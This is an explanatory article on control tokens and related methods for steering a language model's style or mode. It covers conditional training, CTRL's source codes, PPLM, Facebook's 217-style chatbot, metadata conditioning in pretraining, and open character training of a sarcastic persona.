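# Control tokens for switching a language model's mode or style

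## What a control token is and how a model learns it

A control token is a marker, in the text a language model reads or writes, that training has linked to a particular way of behaving. Different markers can make the model use a helpful or sarcastic voice, or make it reason at length before answering or answer immediately. A mode is the way a model behaves under a given marker or prompt, and its default mode is the way it behaves without a marker. Researchers were already using such labels around 2016 to set the politeness of machine translations, and developers of chatbots and reasoning models have since adopted the idea.

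### Predicting text, with and without a label

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", split into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, before training. Each token has an ID number and an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The embeddings change during training, along with the model's other weights. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

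For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, these predictions multiply into a probability for the whole:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Training lowers the loss, $-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, over a large body of text. When the model gives a token a low probability, that token adds a lot to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to make it more likely next time.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a model with labels for the source of a text, put the effect of adding a label $c$ in one line:

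$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

In conditional training, the developer puts a label in front of the text and otherwise runs the usual next-token training. Each prediction then depends on the label as well as on the preceding text.

Two invented examples show how a label gets its meaning. Both contain the question of whether a metal spoon can go in the microwave. The first starts with the label "helpful", and its answer is "No, metal can spark, so take it out." The second starts with "sarcastic", and its answer is "Sure, if the kitchen could use some fireworks." Without the labels, the two inputs are identical up to the first word of the answer. The model then does best by giving "No" and "Sure" half the probability each, for a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on that word in each example. With the labels, the inputs differ in a single vector, and the loss can fall towards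 zero only if the model's prediction depends on that vector.

After training on thousands of these pairs, the model answers in the style the label marks, even though nobody has defined sarcasm for it. If the developer had swapped the two labels throughout the data, a new token named "helpful" would produce sarcastic answers just as reliably.

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, checked that a model uses such labels. They trained on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each with six labels, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among (lower is better). Perplexity on unseen sentences was 24.4 without labels and 23.3 with the correct labels. Giving the wrong value for "personal" raised it to 27.5, while giving the wrong sentiment raised it only to 24.3.

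Ficler and Goldberg's labeling method probably explains much of that gap. They labeled a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my", so the model mostly learned from that label whether to use those pronouns. They took the sentiment label from the score of the whole review and attached it to every sentence, including sentences that expressed no opinion. A model learns from a label whatever the texts carrying it have in common, so a label on texts with little in common has little effect.

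The label also has a competitor, namely the text itself. Once a reply has begun "Sure, if the kitchen", its tone is plain without any label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, take the case of a model that has learned from an unlabelled mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Its prediction for the next token is a weighted average of the predictions that would suit each source:

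$$p_{\text{next}} = w\, p_{\text{Wikipedia}} + (1 - w)\, p_{\text{Reddit}}$$

The weight $w$ is the model's running estimate, from the text so far, of the chance that the source is Wikipedia. Whoever writes the context therefore controls $w$, and a few Reddit-like sentences can tip the model into a "Reddit mode". When the source is supplied as an input, the formula no longer includes this estimate. But a trained model still uses the context, and training does little to make it rely on the label if the two usually agree in the training data. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced their training text to make the label more predictive than before and the preceding words less so.

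A model's behaviour without a label depends on whether its training data included unlabelled examples. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020) compares a chatbot whose training examples always carried a style label with one whose examples carried it 75 percent of the time. The second chatbot learned a default mode from the unlabelled examples. The first was never given an unlabelled input in that training, so its behaviour without a label is unpredictable.

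### Four ways to build the switch

A developer can make a model switch modes using a new vocabulary entry, a fixed text tag, a learned vector or a plain instruction. These methods differ in the resources they require and in who can use them to switch modes.

To control the length of a dialogue system's replies, Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, added a token for "short" to the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They placed it near the start of the input and let the model learn an embedding for it. Such a token starts out meaning nothing, so every new control required another round of training. Labelling can also take a lot of computing. Castillo and colleagues, who described each stretch of text by a large set of automatically extracted features, estimate that labelling a full dataset without repeats would take around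 half as much computing as the pretraining run.

Once trained, a control token takes up a single position in the input and offers some security. Mistral AI's developer documentation page *Control Tokens* explains that the token exists only as an ID number, so nothing a user types can turn into it. This protection holds as long as the software assembling the prompt never converts typed text into the ID, and it doesn't apply against someone running the model on their own machine.

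Most reserved vocabulary entries mark the structure of the text and don't switch the model's mode. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common ones, such as the markers for the start of a text and for the user's turn in a chat.

A fixed text tag is the easiest version to add. It is a string of ordinary characters, always spelled the same way, such as the word "sarcastic" in brackets. It needs no change to the vocabulary, and the model has less to learn in training because it already has some associations with the word. One drawback is that the tag uses several tokens, about three for a short bracketed tag according to Mistral AI. The larger drawback is that any user can type the tag, and so can the author of any web page or document that ends up in the prompt.

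A steering token is a learned vector with no written form. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze a model's weights and trained only a few extra input vectors. For a model with 11 billion weights, five vectors required storing 20,480 numbers per task, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have required another 11 billion. Their largest model did well with a single vector, while most of the smaller ones needed more. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, train one vector per behaviour, such as answering in French. They keep the model frozen and adjust the vector so that the model's predictions with the vector alone match those it makes when given a written instruction.

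Removing the vector restores the original model exactly, because the weights never change. Conditional training of the whole model doesn't guarantee this. Inserting a learned vector requires access to the model's input layer, which customers of a hosted model don't have unless the provider offers it.

Finally, a system prompt can set the mode with a plain-language instruction placed before the conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of telling a chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The model needs no training for the particular mode, as long as it can follow instructions in general. The application's developer usually writes the system prompt, though users can try the same instruction in their own messages. The prompt takes up room in every request, and Radevski and colleagues point to evidence that prompts with the same meaning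 can produce different behaviour. A system prompt is not strictly a control token, since training has tied no particular string to the mode. Training a control token is worthwhile only if it works better than a system prompt.

### Imitating labelled text, or earning a reward

Developers can introduce a control token at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France continues with questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the same loss on example conversations but computes it only on the replies, so the model receives a control token in the prompt as input but isn't trained to predict it.

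Both stages are imitation. Reinforcement learning works differently, and for qualities like tone or helpfulness it usually needs a reward model, a model that gives a reply a single score. To make one, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, together with a judgment of which is better, and train the scores $r$ so that the probability of preferring reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

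A 2-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 88 percent. The language model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it far enough will find replies that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, training maximises

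$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over replies the trained model writes, of the log of the ratio of each reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift counts. Lambert derives that the optimal model gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

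Suppose only two replies are possible, and the starting model gives one of them 10 percent of the time even though it scores 2 points higher than the other. With $\beta = 1$, its share rises to about 45 percent, and with $\beta = 0.5$, to about 86 percent. A reply that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever its score. Reinforcement learning therefore has few replies to reinforce in a mode the model almost never produces, which is a good reason to introduce the mode by imitation first.

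A control token can label the data that a model imitates, marking some replies as sarcastic and others as helpful. It can also indicate how the model's own reply will be rewarded, so that a dry joke scores well after one token and badly after another.

A mode learned by imitation picks up everything its examples share. If the sarcastic examples are also short and careless with facts, the sarcastic mode will be too. When the token selects a reward instead, nobody has to write example answers, but the mode picks up the scorer's mistakes. The scorer also has to take the token into account, or it will push every mode towards the same replies.

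The two kinds of training may generalise differently. Lambert reports a 2025 experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained a model on a street-navigation task, then tested it after changing the form of the directions it had to give. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while fine-tuning on examples lowered it to 1.3 percent. The experiment didn't use control tokens, so it is at most weak evidence about how models learn them.

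### What to measure

Tsai and colleagues test whether the selected behaviour appears by reporting the share of replies that match the requested style. They use a rule for length, with seven tokens or fewer counting as short. For styles like empathy, they use the same classifier that labelled the training data, so a high score may partly reflect the classifier's quirks. They also collected human ratings.

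A high score under the right token does not by itself show that the token controls the behaviour. If a model is sarcastic in 95 percent of replies under both the "sarcastic" and "helpful" tokens, the choice of token makes no difference to how often it is sarcastic. Mode leakage occurs when behaviour from one mode appears while another is selected. Detecting it requires running the same test under every other token and with no token. Training the whole model risks leakage because all the modes share the same weights and their inputs may differ by only one vector. A learned vector on a frozen model cannot leak into the default mode, though it may still disturb other vectors used alongside it.

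To measure how the switch affects quality, Castillo and colleagues had a language model grade each reply for the presence of the requested concept, instruction following and fluency. One rival method, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, nearly matched their own model's concept score, but only when the vector was so strong that the quality of the replies collapsed.

A control token that reduces made-up answers can also reduce correct ones. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a vector for the concept of hallucination, meaning made-up answers, using only 20 paragraphs of definitions, and then instructed the model not to generate it. On 1,000 trivia questions, the share of made-up answers fell from 28.7 to 21.9 percent. Correct answers also fell, from 25.1 to 17.6 percent, because the model declined to answer 60.5 percent of the questions, up from 46.2 percent.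 Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" instead of the vector lowered made-up answers further, to 19.1 percent, and correct answers to 15.5 percent.

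## CTRL: labels for the source of a text

Salesforce Research released CTRL in September 2019, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters and about 50 control tokens, which Keskar and colleagues called control codes. They described it as the largest publicly released language model to date. Until then, control tokens had mostly steered smaller models built for one job, such as translation. CTRL was a general model trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Most of its codes recorded where the text came from, so nobody had to label it by hand.

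### One prompt, two codes

The training text included Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, Amazon reviews, news articles and posts from dozens of Reddit forums. Stories from r/nosleep carried the code "Horror", for example, and questions from r/legaladvice carried "Legal". Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code for the source at the front of each one, so the model never predicted a word far from the code.

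The CTRL paper includes samples that continue the prompt "A knife" under two control codes. With "Horror", the model produced "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front", soon followed by a scream and a weeping spider. With "Reviews", it produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", along with a rating of 4.0 and a remark about a husband who cuts up his own meat.

A secondary code could narrow the choice. "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. The code for general web pages, "Links", took a web address, even an invented one. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the date in it. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for September 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Blair had left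 office in June 2007, so the association the model had learned between years and names was rough.

Some codes also worked in new combinations. Keskar and colleagues combined the code "Diet" with the layout of the translation data, an English line followed by its German version. The model wrote several connected lines about losing ten kilograms, in both languages. With the "Translation" code alone, the model translated each sentence but changed the subject with each new one, because the training data for that code consisted of shuffled sentences.

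All of this evidence consists of printed samples. Keskar and colleagues did not measure how often a code worked.

### Ranking the likely sources of a text

CTRL gives the probability of a text under a code, $p(x \mid c)$. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of a code given a text:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\, p(c')}$$

To rank the possible sources of a sentence, the user runs the model with each code in front of the sentence to get $p(x \mid c)$. The user multiplies this by the prior $p(c)$, the probability of the code before seeing the sentence, and sorts the codes by the product. The denominator in Bayes' rule, $p(x)$, is the same for every code, so it doesn't affect the order.

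The prior can change which code is most probable. Suppose there are only two codes, "Legal" and "Wikipedia", and a sentence is three times as probable under "Legal". With equal priors, "Legal" has a probability of 75 percent. If the priors are proportional to the amount of training text, and there is 20 times as much from Wikipedia, "Wikipedia" has a probability of 87 percent. Keskar and colleagues found that priors based on the amount of data favoured the large sources too heavily, so they gave every code the same prior.

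Some of the resulting rankings are unsurprising. "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" came out closest to r/legaladvice, and two lines of a Shakespeare sonnet came out closest to the Project Gutenberg books. Others depend on small details such as punctuation. For "Global warming is a lie.", r/unpopularopinion ranked first and r/conspiracy second. Removing the full stop changed the top two to r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, and r/science.

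A high rank means that, according to the model, the wording is typical of a source. It doesn't identify a document or show that the people writing there believe the statement, since a forum that often rebuts a claim will also often repeat it. The forum r/science ranked in the top three both for text calling global warming a lie and for text calling it real. Keskar and colleagues warn against reading the rankings as a judgment of truth. The method also always ranks some code first, even when a text resembles none of the sources.

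### What a source label cannot separate

A source label sets subject and style together, because it stands for whatever its texts share. Under the label "Relationships", CTRL continued the prompt "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do". Under "Legal", the neighbor was threatening to sue over the use of a pool. The label changed the events, but both continuations sounded like a worried person posting on a forum. CTRL had no label for rewriting the first complaint in a lawyer's language.

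Web addresses made control a little more flexible. Given an invented CNN address about an interview with George Clooney, CTRL generated an article about his acting career when the address contained "style" and one about the Trump administration when it contained "politics". But this works only where publishers happen to include the distinction in their addresses.

The codes were also fixed before training, and because every training sequence carried one, CTRL never learned a default mode.

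### Steering with a classifier instead

A rival method from the same year needed no labels in the training text. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, took an ordinary model, the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and left its weights alone. Their method, PPLM, uses Bayes' rule in the opposite direction from CTRL's source ranking:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

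The language model supplies $p(x)$, and a small classifier supplies $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a text $x$ has the attribute $a$. For a topic, the classifier can be a list of words, scored by how likely the model is to produce one of them next. For positive or negative sentiment, it is a single trained layer.

Before each new token, the classifier scores the text so far. The software then computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's stored activations so that this score rises. It moves the activations a small step that way, usually three to ten times, and draws the next token from the altered model. With $H$ for the stored activations and $\Delta H$ for the change to them, each step is

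$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering and $\gamma$ controls how far the method evens out large and small gradients. Following the classifier alone would soon produce gibberish that the classifier scores highly, so Dathathri and colleagues added a KL penalty and blended the altered predictions with the original ones. These precautions didn't always work. A passage about a pizza restaurant, steered towards the topic of space, included the phrase "space for an outdoor space space".

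Adding a topic to PPLM requires only a new word list, but generating each token takes several extra passes through the model. CTRL takes a lot of compute to train but generates text without these extra passes.

Dathathri and colleagues had human judges compare CTRL with PPLM. CTRL had no code for two of their seven topics, military and space. On the other five, the judges found 50 percent of CTRL's texts on topic and 56 percent of PPLM's. CTRL did better on sentiment, with 76.7 percent to PPLM's 70.0 percent. Fluency ratings were close in both tests.

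The samples are too small to show which method is better. The sentiment test used 30 texts from CTRL, so CTRL's lead over PPLM amounts to two texts. The comparison also favored PPLM, which generated several candidates for each prompt and kept the one its classifier scored highest, while CTRL generated one. In a separate test without that selection, PPLM scored only 39.6 percent on sentiment.

CTRL's results by topic varied more than the average suggests. All 20 texts under "Christianity" counted as religious, but only a quarter of those under "Legal" counted as legal. To get a positive or negative text, Dathathri and colleagues had to use the "Reviews" label with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0, so the text also took the form of a product review.

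### Source labels since 2025

CTRL is now mainly of historical interest, since a current chat model will write a horror story or a knife review when asked. Researchers have returned to source labels in pretraining, mainly to help models learn more from the same amount of text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model trained on the same amount of text averaged 55.7 percent and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Each result comes from a single training run, though the gain appeared in models from 600 million to 8 billion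 parameters.

The final stretch of training, on unlabelled text, gives the model its default mode. When Gao and colleagues left it out, the model's average score without a label fell to 50.3, well below that of a model trained the standard way. The labels still worked after this stretch. On a common-sense test with no worked examples, the model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6 percent with that of the message board 4chan, and 54.7 percent with no address.

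Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, so the gain in training comes from marking which documents share a source, not from what the addresses mean. Steering with an invented address works only if addresses are meaningful, because a new random string would resemble nothing the model had learned.

Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling text without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on artificial languages. Five binary choices determined the grammar of each text, and half of the training texts had labels revealing up to five of those choices. The models then continued unlabelled texts. The table shows the percentage of grammatical results by prompt length.

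| Labels in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Without a label, the model has to guess the source from the text, as in the earlier example of Wikipedia and Reddit. Higuchi and colleagues argue that training with labels improves the continuation for a known label but gives the model less practice at guessing the label. A long prompt makes the source easy to guess, so the model can then produce the better continuations.

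Tests on real web text fit this account. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with full web addresses in front of 90 percent of documents. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 percent, against 46.7 for the standard model, and it needed only 60 billion training tokens to match the score the standard model reached after 100 billion. With no examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7. They also tried Gao and colleagues' schedule, which removes the labels at the end of training, but it did no better than standard training. Differences in data, models and testing software may explain why the schedule didn't help.

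In that study, labels for quality and topic brought no speedup. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traced this to coarse labels. With a quality score in tenths of a point instead of three levels, the speedup matched that from web addresses. Using both labels together added no benefit by the end of training.

Topic labels turned out to be useful for steering. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi gave each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, so a user could ask for history as a knowledge article or fashion as a personal blog. To strengthen the effect, they computed each token's score with and without the label and exaggerated the difference:

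$$\ell = \ell_{\varnothing} + \gamma\,(\ell_c - \ell_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the score with the label, $\ell_{\varnothing}$ is the score without it, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the label its ordinary effect. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated continuations of 50 health prompts at 8.01 out of 10 without a label, 8.26 with one and 9.07 with $\gamma = 1.5$. On history prompts, the label didn't help at its ordinary strength, but strengthening its effect raised the rating from 5.35 to 7.15.

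Separate labels for topic and format partly provide the control that CTRL lacked. A web address used as a label still mixes the two. The model continued "Paris is known for" with "150 years of medical excellence" under the address of a medical news site, and with food, fashion, nightlife and cinema under Reddit's. Separate labels can also distort the content. With the labels for fashion and personal blogs and $\gamma = 2$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". The GPT-4o ratings covered coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, so they don't show whether a user can change the format without changing the subject.

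## A chatbot with 217 styles, sarcasm among them

In a conversation, the other person usually picks the subject, so a label mostly has to set the tone of the reply. Eric Smith and three colleagues at Facebook AI tested this in 2020 with a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, described in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*. The chatbot had 217 style labels, including "Sympathetic", "Scholarly", "Money-minded" and "Sarcastic".

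### Labelling ordinary conversation

The styles came from Image-Chat, a dataset of about 400,000 utterances in which pairs of people discuss a photograph, each writing in an assigned style. The chatbot could not process images, and some of the text, such as "the dog next to the statue seems bored", makes little sense without them.

Smith and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a mix of Image-Chat conversations with style labels and ordinary dialogue without them. According to a style classifier, the model matched the requested style in 16.7 percent of its replies to Image-Chat conversations but in only 5.7 percent of those to ordinary ones. It also sometimes referred to a picture that didn't exist. The labels may have worked better on Image-Chat because only text about pictures had labels in training.

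In the final version, they used Image-Chat only to train the classifier, which reads a reply and the turn before it and picks one of the 217 styles. They used the classifier to label every utterance in four datasets of ordinary dialogue. They then fine-tuned the chatbot on this dialogue, with the label as a fixed text tag at the end of the context, just before the reply. The same procedure should work for any set of styles with a reasonable classifier, without anyone having to write new conversations in each style.

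The labels looked sensible for whole datasets. In conversations based on Wikipedia articles, the classifier marked 17.5 percent of utterances "Knowledgeable" and 10.1 percent "Scholarly". In responses to someone's emotional story, the most common label was "Sympathetic".

### Dropping a quarter of the labels

The chatbot also had to talk normally when nobody asked for a style. Smith and colleagues trained three versions to see what this required. All of C100's training examples had a style label, none of C0's did, and a random 75 percent of C75's did.

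They tested the versions on contexts from BlendedSkillTalk, one of the four dialogue datasets, and chose target styles at random with equal probability. The table shows how often the classifier detected the target style in a reply, along with the replies' perplexity, computed with a smaller chatbot. In a separate test, people chatted with the model, picked which of five styles it was using and rated how human it seemed from 1 to 5.

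| Version | Classifier match | Perplexity | People's match | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C100 with label | 14.0% | 4.33 | 41.3% | 3.86 |
| C75 with label | 11.7% | 4.23 | 34.9% | 3.77 |
| C100 without label | 0.4% | 4.03 | not tested | not tested |
| C75 without label | 0.5% | 3.76 | 18.2% | 4.10 |
| C0 without label | 0.5% | 3.63 | 14.2% | 4.06 |

Without a label, C100's perplexity was 0.40 higher than C0's, while C75's was only 0.13 higher. Dropping a quarter of the labels removed about two thirds of the harm to the default mode. But when a label was given, the share of replies that the classifier matched to the requested style fell from 14.0 to 11.7 percent, still far above the 0.5 percent expected by chance.

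People guessing at random would have picked the right style 20 percent of the time, close to the result for C75 without a label. When C75 had a label, they did clearly better but were still wrong about two times in three. The label also made C75 seem less human, lowering its rating from 4.10 to 3.77. Ratings for empathy, relevance and engagingness did not change significantly.

Someone still has to choose the style, because it is hard to predict from the conversation. Smith and colleagues measured C75's perplexity on replies that people had written. It was 10.15 without a label and fell to 9.49 with the label the classifier picked after reading the reply. With a label predicted from the previous turn alone, perplexity was 11.14, worse than with no label.

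The study also included PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer an ordinary model while it writes. With two options, very positive and very negative film reviews, PPLM hit the target 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent for C75. With the 217 styles, the rates were 1.7 percent for PPLM and 7.1 percent for C75, and PPLM took an average of 45.6 seconds per reply, compared with 1.7 seconds for C75.

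PPLM's 1.7 percent also came from making ten attempts and keeping the one its own classifier scored highest. A single attempt reached 0.7 percent, barely above chance. C75 scored lower here than in the main test, probably because both methods had to begin with the first three words of a human reply written in a different style.

### A score from a weak classifier

On its own test set, the classifier identified the style a person had been asked to write in only 13.0 percent of the time. That is nearly 30 times better than chance, but such low accuracy makes the 11.7 percent for C75 hard to interpret.

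In one way the classifier probably makes C75 look worse than it is. The list has separate entries for "Caring", "Compassionate", "Empathetic" and "Sympathetic", so a good caring reply counts as a failure if the classifier labels it "Sympathetic".

This measure favors C75 because a classifier trained on Image-Chat also supplied the chatbot's training labels, so the chatbot learned each style as that classifier labeled it, including its mistakes. In Image-Chat conversations, C75 matched the target style 17.2 percent of the time, more often than the people who had been writing in the styles on purpose. C75 probably wasn't better than they were at being romantic or grim, but had learned to write text that the classifier would label with the target style.

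The human test avoids this circularity, so it is better evidence that the labels worked. But it covered only ten styles, which Smith and colleagues chose partly because they were very common in the training data. Across all the styles, the more common a label was in training, the more often C75's replies matched it, with a correlation of 0.66. The average style would therefore probably have scored lower with human judges than these ten did.

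The printed samples show how uneven the control was. When told that mermaids are real and that one had red hair, C75 in "Knowledgeable" mode replied that "Red hair is a recessive allele on chromosome 16." But when asked whether it knew anyone who had "had it done" and could offer a recommendation, it gave the same answer about searching Yelp in four styles, "Youthful", "Absentminded", "Earnest" and "Humble", with only an exclamation mark's difference.

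A label could also change what the chatbot claimed to be. In a conversation about whether some children were well behaved, the "Money-minded" chatbot wrote that it was glad not to pay for daycare, and the "Knowledgeable" one wrote that it had a degree in child development. Smith and colleagues describe the styles as a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and word choices.

### Why sarcasm is hard to label

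Unlike a reply about football, which usually contains words about football, a sarcastic reply may contain nothing unusual. "Nice work" is praise after a good performance and sarcasm after someone drops a tray of glasses, so a classifier can't reliably identify sarcasm from those two words alone.

Smith and colleagues used sarcasm to illustrate why the classifier should be given the previous turn. Adding that turn raised its accuracy only from 12.6 to 13.0 percent, but this is an average over all the styles, most of which depend less on context, and they give no separate figure for sarcasm. In Image-Chat, sarcasm may also depend on the photograph, which the classifier was never given.

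The study contains little evidence about sarcasm in the chatbot's own replies either. "Sarcastic" was not among the ten styles in the human test or the twelve most common labels in any of the dialogue datasets. The long appendix of samples includes two sarcastic replies. In one, someone says their favourite game is "god of war 5", and the chatbot answers "Oh that's a good one. My favorite is Fortnite." In the other, the chatbot says it likes all kinds of music but prefers country, and asks "Do you like to party?"

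Neither reply is obviously sarcastic. The first could be, if the chatbot meant that the choice of game was a joke. But the appendix prints only the last line of each conversation, so a reader has even less context than the classifier had.

Later classifiers do better on the easier task of choosing between two options. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained several such classifiers on the same 7-billion-parameter model and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The classifier that separated ironic from non-ironic text scored 0.78, while those for sentiment and formality each scored 0.90.

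They then used the irony classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, together with rewards for being positive and formal. The classifier labeled the resulting model's text ironic 66.6 percent of the time. This figure has the same weakness as the 2020 figures, because the same classifier provided both the reward and the score.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard for style. De Langis and colleagues asked three annotators which of two texts better fitted a requested style, such as negative and informal. The annotators' agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test did not cover irony.

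### Training sarcasm into the weights

A current chatbot will be sarcastic if asked. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, says that prompting for a character gets "shockingly far" but isn't stable. He describes an alternative, character training, which builds a manner and a set of values into the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both shape their assistants this way, but neither has published its full method.

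Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, including Lambert, released the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters eleven personas, including a sarcastic one that "pokes holes in nonsense" and "deflects bad questions". Each persona starts as a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements.

Next, a larger model receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The model they want to train answers the same questions in its normal voice. Each pair of answers becomes a training example for direct preference optimization (DPO), with the sarcastic answer $y_s$ as the preferred one and the normal answer $y_n$ as the rejected one. The loss for a question $x$ is

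$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_n \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the function that turned score differences into preferences for the reward model. The loss falls as the sarcastic answer becomes more likely, and the normal one less likely, than before training. DPO uses these changes in probability in place of the scores, so it needs no separate reward model.

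In the last step, the model writes its own training text. It produces 10,000 reflections on its character, such as letters to its earlier self and Wikipedia-style biographies, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies discuss in great detail what it is like to watch paint dry. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune the model on all 12,000 texts.

The DPO examples omit the system prompt with the constitution, so the model learns to be sarcastic without being asked. Sarcasm becomes the default mode, whereas C75 kept its default mode separate from its styles. No control token turns the sarcasm off, so the developer has to load a different set of trained weights to change persona.

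The printed replies are much more clearly sarcastic than the ones from 2020. When a user mentioned hearing that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the trained model replied, "Another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research, no doubt," and then pointed out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people get vaccinated. When Maiya and colleagues instead added a vector for sarcasm to the model's activations, it answered the same question with a rant in capital letters.

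One test measured how well the models kept their personas. It added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to the user's questions and used a classifier to guess the persona from the reply. Models that got their persona from a system prompt often returned to the usual assistant voice. The trained models kept their personas best on average.

This result is partly bad news for a developer who wants a sarcastic mode. Some of the instructions were ordinary requests, including one for "a neutral, natural tone and style". A model that stays sarcastic after that request scores well for robustness, even though it has failed to switch modes when the user asked.

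The trained models also stayed in character when the first reply in a conversation came from the original model and the user then said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score was 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third. After the DPO step alone, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84, so training on the model's writing about itself seems to have helped.

Another language model, GLM 4.5 Air, rated the trained version's replies as more coherent than those from a system prompt in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 57 percent for Gemma 3 4B, which is close to a tie. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the in-character answers used for training, so its ratings may be biased toward replies that resemble its own. All these scores are averages over eleven personas. Maiya and colleagues tested general abilities on three of them, which did not include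 the sarcastic one.

### Sarcasm as a menu option

ChatGPT users have been able to pick a sarcastic personality from a menu since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 just got 4 new personalities* lists a dry-witted "Cynic" alongside "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd". In September 2026, the menu had a default and six other personalities, including a sarcastic one called "Cynical".

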